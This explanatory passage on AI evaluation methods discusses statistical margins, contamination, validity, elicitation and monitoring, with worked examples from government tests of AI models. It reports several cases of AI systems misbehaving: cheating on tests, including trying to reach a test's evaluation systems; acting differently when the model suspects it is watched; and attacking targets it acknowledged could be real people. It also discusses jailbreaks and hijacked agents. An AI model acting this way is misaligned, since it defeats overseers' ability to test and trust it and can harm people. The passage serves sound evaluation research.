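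Agents also need a scaffold, the software that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results. CAISI used the same simple scaffold for every model on most agent tasks. It notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and budgets. Using the same scaffold makes models easier to compare but may handicap a model trained to work with a different one.

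CAISI limits how much work an agent can do with a budget in "weighted tokens":

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so its total input grows quickly. Suppose it writes 300,000 tokens and reads 500,000 tokens of distinct material, and rereading brings its total input to 20 million. It has used 300,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 815,000 weighted tokens, close to the limit of one million that CAISI set for PortBench and its main hacking benchmark. A model that works in many short steps may hit that limit sooner than one that does the same work in a few long ones.

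Scores also depend on the grader. Software can check a number or run a program's tests, but a person or another language model usually has to judge free-form answers. The International Network wants evaluators to check a model's grading against human judgements on a representative sample. Even when software does the grading, evaluators must decide whether to give partial credit. A model whose code passes nine out of ten tests on every task scores 90% if the grader counts tests and zero if it counts fully solved tasks. In May, CAISI described its SWE-Bench Verified scores as the share of tasks solved. In July, it described them as the share of test cases passed, although the scores it repeated were unchanged. Anyone trying to reproduce the scores would need to know which description is right.

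Testers also have to check that they are running the model properly. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it in a compressed form that stores each weight in fewer bits, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check for mistakes and for damage from the compression.

For the capability tests in that report, CAISI had the filters around the American models switched off, but the refusals trained into the models remained. Those refusals could still lower a score on a hacking test, so the results are closer to a minimum than to a true measure of what someone who stole the weights could do.

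### How often to repeat each task

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time on every task, and testers run each task five times. The agent will pass 99.8% of tasks if one success is enough, but only 17% if all five runs must succeed. A hacking test should use something like the first rule, because criminals can try again. The second rule is more informative for an agent that issues refunds to customers.

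An agent that averages 70% on a test might fail any task, or it might always succeed on 70% of tasks and always fail the rest. The second kind of agent's owner can give the tasks it fails to a person, but the first kind's owner can't know in advance which tasks those will be. Researchers at Princeton University make this point in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs for each task, and scored them on twelve measures of reliability.

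The researchers group these measures under four headings. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result under the same conditions. Robustness is how well it copes with changes, such as a reworded request or a tool that stops responding. Predictability is whether its confidence matches its success rate. Safety is how often it breaks explicit limits and how bad the consequences are. They found that agents often recovered well from broken tools but failed when someone rephrased a request. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only a little.

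The researchers also found that mistakes in an answer key can distort measurements of reliability more than measurements of accuracy. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When they removed the faulty tasks from a customer-service benchmark, almost every agent's predictability score improved.

The Princeton group says the AI 800-2 draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and wants NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The group has a strong case for agents that act without supervision. But in a quick screening of many models on multiple-choice questions, the money needed to run everything five times would often be better spent on more questions. The researchers describe their findings as preliminary, and newer models may behave differently.

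### Two kinds of accuracy

After scoring a model, testers have to calculate how far they can trust the scores. NIST published a separate report on this in February 2026, AI 800-3, titled *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all possible questions of that kind.

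The two usually have nearly the same best estimate but very different margins of error. Suppose testers ask a model 100 questions ten times each, and it answers correctly 60% of the time. Some questions are harder for it than others, so its true success rate varies across questions, with a standard deviation of 0.35.

The total variance of a single answer to a randomly chosen question is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Differences between questions contribute 0.35² = 0.1225 of this, and the remaining 0.1175 comes from the model's inconsistency when it answers the same question repeatedly.

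If testers care only about these 100 questions, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. Only the inconsistency matters, and it averages out over 1,000 answers:

95% margin = 1.96 × √(0.1175 / 1,000) ≈ 2.1 points

If they care about the wider population, they also have to allow for having drawn unusually easy or hard questions. They have only 100 questions, however many times they ask each one:

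95% margin = 1.96 × √((0.1225 + 0.1175 / 10) / 100) ≈ 7.2 points

A common mistake is to treat all 1,000 answers as independent. That gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.24 / 1,000), or about 3.0 percentage points, which is too wide for the fixed set and much too narrow for the wider population.

| What the testers want to know | 95% margin | Range for a score of 60% | Clearly above a 55% threshold? |
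|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 100 questions | 2.1 points | 57.9% to 62.1% | Yes |
| Accuracy on all such questions | 7.2 points | 52.8% to 67.2% | No |
| Neither (1,000 answers wrongly treated as independent) | 3.0 points | 57.0% to 63.0% | Yes, but for the wrong reason |

If 55% were a safety threshold, the testers could say that the model had passed on this benchmark, but not that it would pass on questions of this kind in general. Officials usually need the second claim, because an attacker doesn't choose problems from the benchmark.

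For the second claim, even unlimited runs of the same 100 questions would reduce the margin only from 7.2 to 6.9 points. If the testers instead collected their 1,000 answers from 1,000 different questions, the margin would be 3.0 points, and the calculation that was a mistake before would be correct. Setting questions aside for tuning widens the margin because fewer remain for the final score. If the testers tuned their prompts on 75 of their 100 questions and scored the other 25, the margin would be about 14 points.

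These formulas assume that the benchmark's questions resemble a random sample of the wider population, but usually nobody drew such a sample. Test writers wrote the questions they could think of, and real attacks may differ from all of them. The larger margin accounts for random variation in which questions are sampled, but not for that difference.

### Separating hard questions from inconsistent answers

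Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a way to estimate both sources of variation together, with a generalized linear mixed model. Researchers in other fields have long used this statistical technique, but AI evaluators seldom do. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty δ. The chance p of a correct answer follows from the difference between them:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

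When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. The chance falls to 27% if the question is one unit harder and rises to 73% if it is one unit easier. "Generalized" means that the method can handle outcomes such as right and wrong, as well as measurements on a continuous scale. "Mixed" means that it combines fixed quantities, here the abilities, with random ones, here the difficulties. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population of questions, which lets it estimate generalized accuracy.

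The method attributes variation to difficulty if a model gets one question right every time and another wrong every time, and to inconsistency if it gets both right about half the time. The estimates also show which questions are unusual. For example, a question that strong models fail and weak ones pass may have a wrong answer in the key.

Keller and colleagues tried this on simulated data and on 22 frontier models with three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were almost the same as simple averages but had narrower margins of error. Some pairs of AI models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A leaderboard could therefore correctly rank one of them above the other on its own questions without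 giving a buyer good reason to expect a difference on new ones.

The method also showed differences that an average hides. A group of models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about judging whether arguments are logically valid. Some table questions were much harder than others, but the models answered each one more consistently than they answered the argument questions, which were more alike in difficulty. A developer might fix the problem with the tables by studying the hard ones. For the arguments, asking each question several times and taking the majority answer could help, at least where the model is right more often than not.

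On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially difficult for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels had little connection with how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different things may be hard for people and models, or that the labels may be poor even for people. Either way, testers shouldn't assume that a model that fails "easy" questions will also fail "hard" ones.

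The mixed model's narrower margins depend on extra assumptions, such as that difficulties follow a particular kind of distribution. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, but an official who sees only the final margin has to trust that they did. The simple average with the wider-population formula is less precise but much easier to audit. For a decision that someone may challenge, it would be sensible to report both results and investigate if they conflict.

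### When success is rare

A dangerous ability may appear in only a few attempts out of a hundred. If a model has a chance p of success each time, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is 2%, testers who make 30 attempts have a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of seeing no successes and reporting that the model never succeeded. With 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 98%, so an attacker with patience and a modest budget would probably succeed.

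Thirty straight failures rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 9.5%. Testers need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds 2% of the time. The earlier specification for cyber capability set the highest acceptable success rate at 3.4%. Showing with the same confidence that a model is below that rate takes 87 attempts without a success. This would cost about $14,600 at $168 per attempt, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the Zero Energy range.

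UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts in their joint test. Its true success rate could be anywhere between about 0.3% and 45%, so ten attempts are too few to establish whether it is above or below a 3.4% threshold. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it includes progress made in failed attempts. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, GLM-5.2 averaged 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

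Testers can save some money by deciding during a test where to spend it. AISI released a free tool, optstop, that keeps running a test where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimate is "precise or stable enough", in AISI's words. Testers should fix the stopping rule in advance, because a tester who can stop whenever the running score looks good will tend to stop when it is high by chance.

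### HiBayES and small samples

Long agent tasks can cost hundreds of dollars each, so testers may have fewer than 20 results for a given skill. Conventional tests of whether two averages differ rely on approximations that work best with large samples. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at AISI, 2025) presents a method for small samples, with software to run it.

Their method builds on the same family of statistical models as NIST's but adds two things. First, it accounts for how the data are grouped, with repeated attempts belonging to tasks, tasks to subjects, and subjects to broader domains. Estimates at each level can use data from the others through "partial pooling", which moves an extreme result from a small sample towards its group's average.

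As a simplified example, suppose a model solves 50% of cyber tasks overall, and its true success rates on different kinds of task have a standard deviation of 10 points. If it solves eight of ten code-breaking tasks, partial pooling gives those ten results a weight of 0.29 and estimates its true success rate on code-breaking at 0.5 + 0.29 × 0.3, or about 59%. If it had solved 160 of 200, the weight would be 0.89 and the estimate 77%, because the estimate depends less on the other tasks when there is more data on code-breaking.

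This usually makes estimates more accurate, but it can be a problem in safety testing. If a developer has trained a model intensively in code-breaking, the 80% may be real, and pooling would hide much of it. Testers should therefore look at surprising results separately and run more attempts before adjusting them toward the average.

The second addition is a Bayesian calculation. Testers state in advance how plausible they consider different success rates, then use the data to update those beliefs. The result is a probability, which suits decisions near a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a threshold of 25% correct answers. The difference between scores of 24.9% and 25.1% is too small to separate a harmless model from a dangerous one, so an official can instead ask how likely it is that the true rate exceeds 25%, and act if that probability is too high.

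With very little data, the starting beliefs can dominate the result. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, and the invented threshold is 3.4%. If the testers start by treating every success rate as equally plausible, the probability that the model is over the threshold is about 95%. If they start by expecting a rate of about 1%, held as firmly as if it came from a hundred earlier attempts, the probability is about 11%. A government that uses this method for a threshold should publish or at least record its starting beliefs before the test, and show how the result changes under different ones.

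HiBayES and AI 800-3 therefore suit somewhat different problems. The example in NIST's AI 800-3 uses hundreds of cheap questions and estimates how far the result extends to new ones. AISI's HiBayES is most useful when each result is expensive and the testers have related results to draw on. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that it takes more work to set up and check than a conventional test.

### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

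CAISI's reports show how well the American government follows these practices. The most useful is the May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, in which CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

CAISI committed itself to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It included PortBench, which it had built and not published, and a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outsiders may have seen. DeepSeek could hardly have trained its model on either. CAISI kept scaffolds and budgets the same across models, used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its installation. It reported these scores:

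| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
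| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Combined score | All five | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI calculated the combined score with the same equation as above. It borrowed the approach from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

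The individual scores are more mixed. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, all in science or mathematics. It was slightly behind on two, and 14 to 17 points behind on the other three, which were hacking, PortBench and the puzzles. CAISI weights the five subjects equally, and hacking and the puzzles have only one benchmark each in this table. If only these nine benchmarks counted, the three on which DeepSeek did worst would therefore carry half the weight.

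The weighting is defensible, because the mathematics tests are too easy to show much and officials have good reason to care about hacking. But the eight-month lag applies to a particular mixture of subjects. According to CAISI, the benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggest a lag of about two months. Either DeepSeek chose tests that suited its model, or the model had learned the kinds of question in public tests better than the skills they are meant to measure. Eight months is more believable, because CAISI's unpublished tests are better evidence than a developer's own selection.

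The hacking result is the weakest part because CAISI ran only some of the 285 challenges, estimated the rest with its statistical model, and doesn't say how many it ran. AISI has since compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models on 70 cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and found it about as capable as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. This doesn't contradict CAISI's figure, which covers all five subjects, but AISI's result is more useful to officials who care mainly about cyber attacks. Both institutes found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

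CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI compared costs only on tasks both models solved. Customers also pay for failed attempts, so this comparison would understate the cost of a model that takes a long time on tasks it fails.

### The choice of comparison models and CAISI's critics

CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 shows how much a result depends on the models chosen for comparison. CAISI emphasised that this Chinese model lagged behind leading American ones. It scored below GPT-5 on seven of eight benchmarks, but above gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on seven of eight. A company that needs a model it can download and run on its own machines would care more about the comparison with gpt-oss. CAISI printed both sets of scores in the same table but gave no margins of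 error.

The September 2025 report on DeepSeek drew the sharpest criticism. CAISI had tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and found that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Hijacking attacks succeeded 12 times as often against agents using DeepSeek's most secure model as against agents using American frontier models. With a common jailbreak (a trick to get around safeguards), the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

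In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the findings showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the report a "political hit piece disguised as science" and objected that there was no evidence of backdoors, spyware or stolen data.

Hartford is right that Lutnick claimed more than the tests showed. A model that attackers can easily hijack is dangerous to rely on whichever country it comes from, and the tests did not measure whether being foreign makes a model dangerous. Hartford's point about backdoors is less persuasive, because NIST doesn't allege any in its summary. The summary describes hijacked agents sending out login details in a simulation, which is a weakness in the model and not evidence of a hidden purpose.

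CAISI's later reports also give reason to doubt that it simply writes what its ministry wants. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek's new model was usually cheaper than its American equivalent, and listed this among its key findings.

CAISI's reporting has improved as well. The July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 gives a margin for almost every score and explains which safeguards were on. Readers still need to be careful with the margins, because they appear to be standard errors, which must be roughly doubled to give a 95% margin. For example, CAISI prints a margin of 2.9 points for a score of 39.3% on 285 hacking challenges. That matches the standard error, and the 95% margin is about 5.7 points. The Kimi K3 report two weeks later used 95% intervals in its charts.

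A larger limitation of the safeguard comparisons in the GLM-5.2 report is that CAISI tested the American models with the filters their developers add for the public, but tested the Chinese models without any extra filters, as if someone had downloaded them. This comparison is realistic for a company choosing between an American service and a Chinese model on its own servers, but it is a poor way to find out which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably, because the American results also reflect the separate filters.

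Outsiders can check CAISI's methods in this way only for Chinese models. Officials told the unit in June 2026 to stop publishing its model reviews, but it later published reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so the restriction seems not to apply to foreign models in practice. Every CAISI evaluation of a named model that NIST lists since September 2025 is of a Chinese developer's model. CAISI used American models as comparisons in those reports, so it has the results to publish fuller assessments of them too.

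## How test results mislead and how to notice

The margins of error in CAISI's reports account only for random variation. They don't get wider if a model has memorised the questions or behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, so testers have to check for those problems separately.

### Leaked test questions

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways this happens. Developers may collect the benchmark's own files when they gather training data from the web. They may also collect blog posts and teaching materials that work through the questions, or fine-tune a model on questions and answers that resemble the benchmark. Some deliberately include test questions to rank higher on a leaderboard. Filters that search for matching strings of words miss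 paraphrases, which can reveal nearly as much as the original questions.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of new questions and 95% of those it has already seen. If a fifth of the benchmark has leaked, the model scores 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%, seven points more than it would on an entirely new test. The models' scores on the mathematics tests in CAISI's July 2026 report were so close that an extra seven points could have moved the lowest-scoring model to the top.

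A developer may not know that its model has trained on leaked test questions. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that such training looks normal. The model's training error falls, its benchmark accuracy rises, and none of the usual measurements can distinguish memorised answers from a real gain. To tell them apart, someone has to use an outside measurement, such as a withheld version of the benchmark or questions written after the developer finished collecting data.

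Freshly written questions are the clearest check for contamination. Models did significantly worse on new questions resembling GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) takes this as a likely sign of contamination, but the new questions could also be harder. Testers can test this by giving both sets to an older model whose developer finished collecting training data before the original questions appeared. If that model does equally well on both, difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop. Testers would also need about 740 questions in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the seven-point gap in the example.

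When nobody can write that many questions, an auditor can alter the existing ones. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) describes an audit that deletes, rewrites and adds noise to the information in a problem, then looks for anomalies in the scores. If a model still answers correctly after the auditor removes a number needed to solve the problem, it has probably seen the original. The audit found suspicious gains of different sizes in many models, so two models with similar scores may deserve very different amounts of trust. Readers can't correct a leaderboard by subtracting the same number of points from every model's score.

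People who can see only the published scores can try the method in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), which compares benchmarks to see whether scores on one rose unusually after that benchmark's release. Real progress in the subject could cause a similar rise. People checking scores can also focus on the hardest questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that much of the useful information in a contaminated benchmark lies in the few questions that remain difficult and have not leaked. But a score based on a few questions has a wide margin of error.

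Keeping new questions secret delays contamination but doesn't prevent a slower form of it. Bean and colleagues point out that developers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular test and drop the others, so over the years their methods come to fit the test even if no question leaks. New questions in the same style would not reveal this, so testers would need a different kind of test for the same ability.

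### Benchmarks that measure something else

A benchmark with no leaked questions can still have poor construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it's named after. Bean and colleagues examined how often researchers guard against this. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks of language models. They used a language model to narrow these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. The experts answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering the ability it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims.

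About 78% of the articles defined the ability their benchmark was meant to test, but experts judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some evidence that the benchmark was valid appeared in 53.4% of the articles.

These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two experts reviewed the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and its coverage ends before CAISI built PortBench. It is good evidence that weak validity is common in published research, but it can't show whether a particular government test is sound.

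A benchmark score can overstate or understate what a model can do. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle harder arithmetic. The required answer format can also distort a score. Suppose a model knows 90% of the answers but produces the required computer-readable format only 80% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, it scores 72%, which understates its knowledge. This matters for a test of dangerous knowledge, because an attacker can use a correct answer in any format.

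Alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as people intend, often measure qualities whose definitions are contested, such as "harmlessness". A model that refused every request could get a perfect score on a carelessly designed harmlessness test and still be useless.

Testers can often spot weak validity by reading the model's answers. If failures come from the format or confusing instructions, the benchmark is partly measuring those. Testers should also read the successful answers, since models sometimes cheat. AISI once misconfigured a cyber test, making it impossible to solve. The model tried persistently to cheat, even running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. If the model had found a shortcut, a grader that checked only the final answer could have recorded a skill the model didn't have.

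Another check comes from psychology. Two tests of the same ability should rank models in much the same order (convergent validity), while tests of different abilities should agree less closely (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this check to 56 AI benchmarks. Discriminant validity is difficult to test in language models because a stronger model tends to do better at almost everything, so scores for chemistry and programming may rise together even though the two tests measure different things. Comparing only models of similar overall strength would help, but there may not be enough of them.

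Once testers know what is distorting a score, they can measure it separately or remove it, for example by letting the model retry when its answer is in the wrong format. They can also use more realistic tasks, which cost more to build and grade. These remedies don't help when people disagree about what "harmless" means.

### Testers who stop too soon

A tester who reports that a model can't do a task may only have failed to get the model to do it. Bean and colleagues describe an experiment by Phuong and colleagues in which repeated trials changed the conclusion. The models could do the tasks, but their best results came from answers they produced only rarely, so a tester who tried each task once would probably have reported that they couldn't.

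Tests of safeguards can mislead in the same way. AISI's specialists look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. According to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, between one generation of models and the next. That is an improvement, but they still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

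Suppose a jailbreak takes five hours to find on average, and the search is equally likely to succeed at any moment. A team that stops after one hour has only an 18% chance of finding it, so it will usually report a clean result. A team that searches for 15 hours has a 95% chance. The public can search for far longer. If a thousand people each try for an hour, their total search time is 200 times the average needed to find the jailbreak.

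If a model's score was still rising when testers ran out of time or money, they probably stopped too soon. They can check this by reporting results at a quarter, half and all of the budget. If the model solved 10%, 18% and 31% of the tasks at those points, more effort would probably have raised the score again. Testers may also have stopped too soon if the model failed for simple reasons, such as a tool that kept returning errors, or if a second team gets a much higher score from the same model.

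The remedy is to match the budget an attacker could have, and to continue testing until the score levels off. But a score can also level off because the model lacks a tool it needs. A model without a working debugger may stop improving after an hour, then improve a great deal once it has one. Testers can't try tools that don't exist yet, which is another reason to put an expiry date on the result.

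### Models that recognise a test

In a British government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The test was part of the work behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the figure the next day in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

A test is weaker if the model suspects it is being tested, because officials have to infer how the model will behave with customers from how it behaved with testers. That inference depends on the model acting the same way in both settings. If it suspects a test in almost every trial but seldom in ordinary work, the trials mostly show how it behaves when it suspects a test, which may not be how it behaves with customers.

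Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 960 of 1,000 trials, and testers see bad behaviour in ten of the 1,000, a rate of 1%. If suspicion makes no difference, the rate in ordinary use may also be about 1%. But if the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, all ten cases came from the other 40 trials, where the rate was 25%. Testers can't tell which is true from the overall rate alone.

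A perfect score can mislead if the model suspects it is being tested. A thousand clean trials would normally rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate of bad behaviour above 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in all but 40 trials, and only those 40 resemble ordinary use, the results rule out only a rate above about 7%.

The 96% figure does not itself show that the model behaved differently. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and it could recognise a test and carry on as usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic asks Claude to do this in its published constitution. The important question is how much a model's behaviour depends on suspecting a test.

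Anthropic measured part of this in its audit of Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that show some of what is happening inside the model, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the readings connected awareness of a test with a choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This criterion is narrower than AISI's, which may be why the share is so much lower than 96%. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair because a reader needs the size and direction of the effect to adjust the test results.

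In a small experiment described in the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, then added one sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap, which suggests that its low cheating rates on most of the traps overstated its honesty. The author calls the work very tentative. The main comparison used a single environment and, because such measurements are expensive, only one added sentence.

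Models from more than one company show awareness of tests. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that by June 2026 Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Models' ability to recognise simulations also makes improvements hard to interpret. After AISI's July 2026 incident, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% for its predecessor, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Better training could explain the drop, but so could a better ability to recognise a simulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. Both may be partly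 right, and a lower rate in simulations isn't enough to tell them apart.

The easiest sign to look for that a model suspects a test is a remark saying so in its written reasoning. But Anthropic acknowledged in its assessment of Mythos 5 that models don't always put this awareness into words. Researchers can also look for it in the model's internal activity, then suppress the relevant signals and see whether the behaviour changes. Yalvaçer describes this method in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. It requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack, and suppressing one signal may disturb others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

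Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

More realistic tests should help, because a model has less reason to suspect them. Testers could copy the files, interruptions and dull requests of real work. But a model may learn to notice subtler signs, and AISI's July incident showed the risk of making a test more realistic by including the live internet. Testers should also compare trials in which they tell the model about the test with trials in which they don't. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one is only modest reassurance, because the model may have suspected a test in both kinds of trial.

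Bad behaviour is informative even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the July incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that Mythos 5 often decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, whatever the model says about simulations. This seems right, because a model that wrongly decides real people are simulated can harm them.

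### Changes after the test

Developers often change a model after testers have finished. According to the LessWrong post *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, AISI's first results for Mythos Preview came from an early version, and AISI later found a substantial gap in ability between that version and the final one. An official who relied on the first results would have been judging a different model from the one people received.

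A system can also change while the model stays the same. The supplier of the water utility's assistant might let it install repairs as well as recommend them. The technicians might stop checking its rankings after a few good months, or an attacker might publish a new jailbreak.

NIST's main work on this is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March as AI 800-4. CAISI held three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 participants and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting paper lists six kinds of monitoring and the difficulties with each. The examples in the last column apply them to the water utility.

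| Kind of monitoring | What it covers | Example at the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does it still rank the dangerous flaws first? |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Does it process each notice within a minute? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Do the technicians still catch its mistakes? |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Can a false notice change the rankings? |
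| Compliance | Laws, standards and internal rules | Does it keep the records the utility needs? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Do many utilities now overlook the same flaw? |

The participants asked what baseline to compare a system with and how large a change should trigger a review. They had no agreed standards or schedule for monitoring, and no agreed rule for when to repeat an evaluation. Gradual decline, or "drift", is hard to detect because the correct answers often arrive late, cost a lot to obtain or don't exist. Companies also have little incentive to report incidents. Open-weight models are even harder to monitor because there may be no central organisation that sees how people use them.

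Rao and colleagues set out to document these problems, so their report doesn't give utilities a monitoring procedure. Their literature review also stops in June 2025, before most of the agents in use in late 2026 existed. The report is still useful as a checklist, particularly for a buyer who has thought only about whether the system works.

The utility could watch for drift by giving the assistant the same 500 old notices every month and comparing the answers notice by notice. Suppose the assistant gets 450 right in March and 432 in April. If the utility treats these as two separate samples, the drop could easily be chance. But if 30 answers went from right to wrong and only 12 from wrong to right, chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time, so the utility has good reason to ask the supplier what changed.

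A fixed set of notices can't show how the assistant handles new kinds of flaw, and the old notices may leak into its training data. The utility should therefore add recent notices as its engineers settle the right answers. It should also repeat the full evaluation whenever the supplier changes the model, gives it a new tool or extends its permissions. A contract can require the supplier to announce these changes, which is much better than relying on the utility to notice them.

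### What a clean result supports

How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how likely the test was to reveal a dangerous model. Let π be the chance, before the test, that the model is dangerous, and s the chance that the test would reveal it if it were. If the test never flags a harmless model, the chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous is:

P = π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π)

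Suppose officials estimate a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. If the test detects 90% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers that estimate to about 2%. If weak elicitation or the model's awareness of the test cuts the detection rate to 30%, a clean result lowers the estimate only to about 15%.

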